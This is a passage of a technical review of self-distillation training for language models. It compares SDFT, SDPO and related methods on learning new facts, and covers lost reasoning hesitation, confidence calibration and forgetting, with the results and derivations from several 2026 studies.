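Shenfeld and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions and answers about the articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A strictly correct answer has every detail right, while a leniently correct one contains some correct information and nothing false. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts but aren't directly about them.

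| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT came close to the model that had the article in its context. Its advantage over SFT on indirect questions suggests that the model stored the facts in a more usable form. But SDFT allows the teacher's prompt to include passages of text as well as sample answers. If the prompt included passages in this test, the teacher had more information than the SFT answers contained, which may explain part of the gap. All the questions also concerned disasters in the training articles, so the results don't show whether the model had learned to guess, that is, whether it would invent details about a disaster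 it had never learned about.

For skills, Shenfeld and colleagues first checked that the teacher was good enough to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and 100% with one in its prompt. A perfect score is unsurprising when the prompt contains the right answer, so they also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, while the distribution of a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations was 1.26 nats away.

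Models trained with SDFT learned to use tools and answer chemistry and medical questions better than models trained with SFT, and they lost much less performance on six unrelated benchmarks. Part of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. Training the student instead on answers written by the same teacher, as in the rewriting approach, worked better than SFT on human demonstrations but worse than SDFT.

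SFT and SDFT differed most when used to train a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, because the short answers taught it to reason less. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and answers still averaged 4,180 tokens.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long, because the student model generates new answers throughout training. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. The researchers also found it hard to turn a model that didn't reason step by step into one that did with SDFT.

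### Feedback in place of a demonstration

The teacher's extra information can come from the student's own attempts instead of from a person. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the teacher error messages from running the student's code, or one of the student's correct attempts at the same problem. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), can therefore learn from a group of attempts that all failed, as long as the error messages show what went wrong.

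On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. SDPO's answers were also much shorter, in some cases by a factor of 11. On the LiveCodeBench v6 programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. Both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with some of the test cases hidden, so the programming result is weak evidence of how they would perform on new problems.

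The teacher can have information that the student lacks, as in an example from Hübotter and colleagues. A user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes one that includes *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then gives a low probability to the "+ 1" in the code, and training makes the student less likely to write it. But the original request didn't say to leave *n* out, so the student may apply this user's preference to a later user who wants *n* included.

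### When the teacher has no reason to hesitate

The averaging result from earlier applies here, with the demonstration as the hidden information, so the student should pick up any wording the teacher uses with every demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues observed this in their students, which sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this, but they describe it as a workaround.

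A lack of hesitation is harder to notice than an odd opening phrase. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 maths problems that it solved between one-eighth and half of the time. They varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and counted how often the model used ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

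| Added to the problem | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in its prompt. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on the easier MATH500 set from 92.2% to 65.5%. Training on 800 correct answers that it had written without the solution barely changed either score. The same model wrote both sets and every answer was correct, so neither authorship nor correctness explains the difference.

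Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed uncertainty, which normally prompts the model to check its work and try another approach. But the answers also became much shorter, which explains most of the fall from 182.5 markers to 8.8. At the unaided answers' rate of about 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, a guided answer of 1,873 tokens would have had about 26. The actual rate was about 5 per 1,000. To test their explanation, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. The answers also got shorter, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less uncertainty from the effect of reasoning less.

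On-policy training didn't prevent the problem. The same model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on another competition after SDPO with full solutions, while GRPO slightly improved both. The damage was greater when the teacher's weights followed the student's, even slowly. Kim and colleagues suggest that a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which trains the student to be more confident still.

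Whether this does harm seems to depend on the number and variety of training problems. The chemistry set on which SDPO did well has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test uses the same types. The maths set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use different ones. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, the model trained with SDPO quickly learned to solve them with short answers. At 512 problems, GRPO did better even on the training problems. A model may have little need to reconsider its reasoning on kinds of question it has practised, but it does need to on new kinds.

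These results are compatible with the gains that Shenfeld and colleagues found with Olmo-3-7B-Think. Their medical demonstrations gave answers without reasoning, so the teacher still had to generate the reasoning that led to them. SDFT shortened that model's answers by 9%, close to the 8% drop in length that Kim and colleagues found when they removed the reasoning trace from the solution.

### Stated confidence

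Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to state their confidence as a number at the end of each answer. They argue that a teacher with the answer in its prompt is always nearly certain, and that the student learns this certainty without the evidence for it. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
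|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight cases, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. Accuracy rose faster, so the gap between the two shrank every time in their figures, although they write that it grew. The models were badly overconfident before distillation and somewhat less so afterwards.

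A comparison with GRPO also suggests that much of the overconfidence has causes other than the better-informed teacher. GRPO uses no such teacher, yet its calibration error was higher than SDPO's in three of the four cases. On science questions with Olmo, for example, it was 0.353 for GRPO and 0.286 for SDPO.

The clearest damage from SDFT is that a model's stated confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 39.6% to 8.5% after SDFT because the model reported almost the same confidence every time. A user could no longer use it to decide which answers to check. But for Olmo on the same task, the measure rose from 35.1% to 50.3%.

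### What the theory predicts

Zhang and colleagues also argue that matching a more certain teacher must make the student's own probabilities too sharp. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, for either direction of the KL divergence. With the forward divergence, the best student is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The reverse case needs a separate calculation. Let $q_R$ be the teacher's distribution when its hidden information is $R$, and $p$ the student's. Then

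$$\mathbb{E}_R[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_R)] = \sum_a p(a)\log p(a) - \sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}_R[\log q_R(a)] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g) - \log Z,$$

where

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_R[\log q_R(a)]\big)$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, the minimum is at $p = g$, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, and *AVSD* (2026) both derive this result.

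Suppose the student assigns equal probability to twenty counties. A teacher given the answer assigns a probability of 97.1% to the right county, 0.1% to each of the others, and 1% to "I don't know."

| Answer | Teacher | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right county | 97.1% | 4.95% | 3.7% |
| Each of the other 19 | 0.1% | 4.95% | 3.7% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 1% | 26% |

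Neither student is overconfident about the county. The reverse divergence makes the student much more cautious than the teacher, because "I don't know" is the only answer that every teacher gives a moderate probability. But the formula works the same way for any answer. If the teachers gave that 1% to a well-known county that the model names by default, the student would name that wrong county 26% of the time. If they gave "I don't know" a probability of one in a million, the student would almost never say it.

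Wording is different. If the teacher's next-token probabilities are the same whatever the demonstration contains, both means leave them unchanged. This can be true of a standard opening phrase and, at least roughly, of "Confidence: 0.99", which a teacher with the answer will write whether the answer is Hubbard County or anywhere else. A student can therefore spread its probability over twenty counties, pick one and report near-certainty. This would explain why stated confidence rose even if the underlying probabilities did not become more concentrated.

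Measurements during training are also evidence against general sharpening. When Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary self-distillation from written solutions, the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities reached 0.70, compared with 0.49 for a variant with a smaller information gap. But higher entropy doesn't mean more varied solutions. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of this research, Robert and Qader (2026) report that a self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher token entropy than a GRPO-trained one but found fewer distinct solutions. Self-distillation raised the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

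The information gap isn't always harmful. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a hidden signal that determines only which of two equally good phrasings the teacher uses. The student can't predict the phrasing, so it can never bring the forward loss to zero, but its answers are no worse. The remaining loss therefore doesn't measure how much harm the gap does.

### Correcting the confidence

In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD (Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation), the student first writes several answers to each training question without help, and a checker records the share that are right. The developer then replaces the confidence number in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt with this share. The student still learns the reasoning from the better-informed teacher, but it learns its confidence from its own success rate.

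On tool use with Qwen3-8B, this cut average confidence after SDFT from 99.6% to 69.9%, while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. Right answers now had higher confidence than wrong ones 55.5% of the time, up from 8.5%. Eight answers per question were enough. But on science questions, the same model became underconfident by about 12 points, and Olmo trained with SDPO remained overconfident by almost 23 points.

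The success rate is measured per question, so if a model gets a question right half the time, its right and wrong answers both get a confidence target of 50%. That number can still help a user decide which questions to check. The improvement in calibration also partly carried over to a new subject. After training on tool use alone, the calibration error on science questions was 0.358 with CaOPD, which is still poor but better than the 0.599 with SDFT. CaOPD doesn't restore the hesitation inside the reasoning, because it leaves that part of the teacher's signal unchanged.

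### Training only on answers that turned out right

Hossain and colleagues looked for where the teacher's advantage is largest. They cut off the student's solutions partway and let the model finish them, with and without the reference solution in its prompt. When the original attempt had failed, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher therefore depends on the reference solution most when the student's attempt failed, and about 70% of the training text in ordinary self-distillation came from attempts that never reached a right answer.

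OASIS samples eight answers to each problem and trains only on the shortest one that matches the answer key. The teacher's extra context is another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. The table shows average accuracy on three maths competitions. In the larger run, ordinary self-distillation trained on four times as many problems.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | Ordinary, larger run | OASIS |
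|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 40.2 | – | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

Compared with the larger run, OASIS has almost no advantage at 4 billion parameters and a one-point advantage at 8 billion. OASIS still generated four times as many answers as that run, but it needs only final answers and no written solutions.

OASIS avoids the information gap mostly by leaving out the human information. The answer key is the only part of its training that comes from a person, and a problem that the student never solves contributes nothing. OASIS would not teach the model where Benedict is. It is closer to rejection sampling than to translating demonstrations, except that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token and doesn't just copy the selected text.

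The demonstration may matter less in maths than the method's description suggests. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues attribute 55% of the difference between teacher and student to the template that switches on the model's thinking mode, and only 30% to the content of the reference solution. Robert and Qader describe evidence that feedback tailored to the student's errors works better than a full solution. In one comparison, a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher when the teacher was shown this version instead of the reference solution.

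### Showing the teacher less

Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler remedy, removing the reasoning trace from the solution before the teacher sees it. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this reduced the loss in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Robert and Qader propose, as a general rule, that extra information is safe to show the teacher if the student could reconstruct it from the information it will have when it is used. They rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show, and plans, hints and error messages as safer. They note that existing studies only partly support this ranking, since no study has compared all the kinds of information under the same conditions.

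Their review covers only mathematical reasoning, and the rule doesn't fit new facts well. No student could work out the effects of a 2025 earthquake from a question about it, yet SDFT taught such facts better than SFT did. The student can store facts that appear in training, but questions about other facts are dangerous because only the teacher's manner of answering carries over to them.

*AVSD* gives the teacher help in several separate versions, such as a full solution, a partial solution and a final answer. It relies mainly on the geometric mean of the resulting distributions, which favours tokens that every version supports, and adds support from a single version only when the others agree on the direction of the change. On maths competitions, AVSD beat the best alternative by 3.1 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.2 with Qwen3-4B. Replacing the correct final answer with a wrong one in one of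 the three versions lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

*DemoPSD* (2026) takes a geometric mean of the teacher's and student's token probabilities, which suppresses tokens that only the teacher favours. This may be useful when those tokens are shortcuts, but it also suppresses new facts, such as the county name "Hubbard", because only the teacher favours them. Using agreement between several teachers should be safer for facts, because every version of the help could contain the county while the phrasing varied.

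### Disagreements between studies

Researchers disagree about how much self-distillation makes a model forget. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused much less forgetting than SFT. A later study, *Denser ≠ Better*, found that it caused more forgetting than RL when a model learned several tasks in sequence, and that it sometimes collapsed. Robert and Qader contrast the two studies and suggest that SFT causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less and RL the least. However, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO preserved earlier abilities better than GRPO. The studies used different tasks and training schedules, and nobody has yet compared all these methods using the same ones.

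Many of the reported differences are also small compared with the noise. An AIME competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Robert and Qader cite work in which changing the random seed alone moved scores by up to 15 points. The fall from 54.8% to 20.2% in Kim and colleagues' experiment is too large to dismiss as noise, but Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the half-point advantage of OASIS at 1.7 billion parameters is small enough to be noise.

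Nguyen and colleagues propose checking whether the teacher scores right answers higher than wrong ones before relying on its scores. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Five ways of adding the scores to RL produced accuracies of 24% to 34%, compared with 64.2% for RL that used only the final answers. For Qwen3-8B on biology questions, a right answer outscored a wrong one at least 81% of the time, and self-distillation worked well. The check needs an answer key, so it can't be used for the many demonstrations that have no single right answer.
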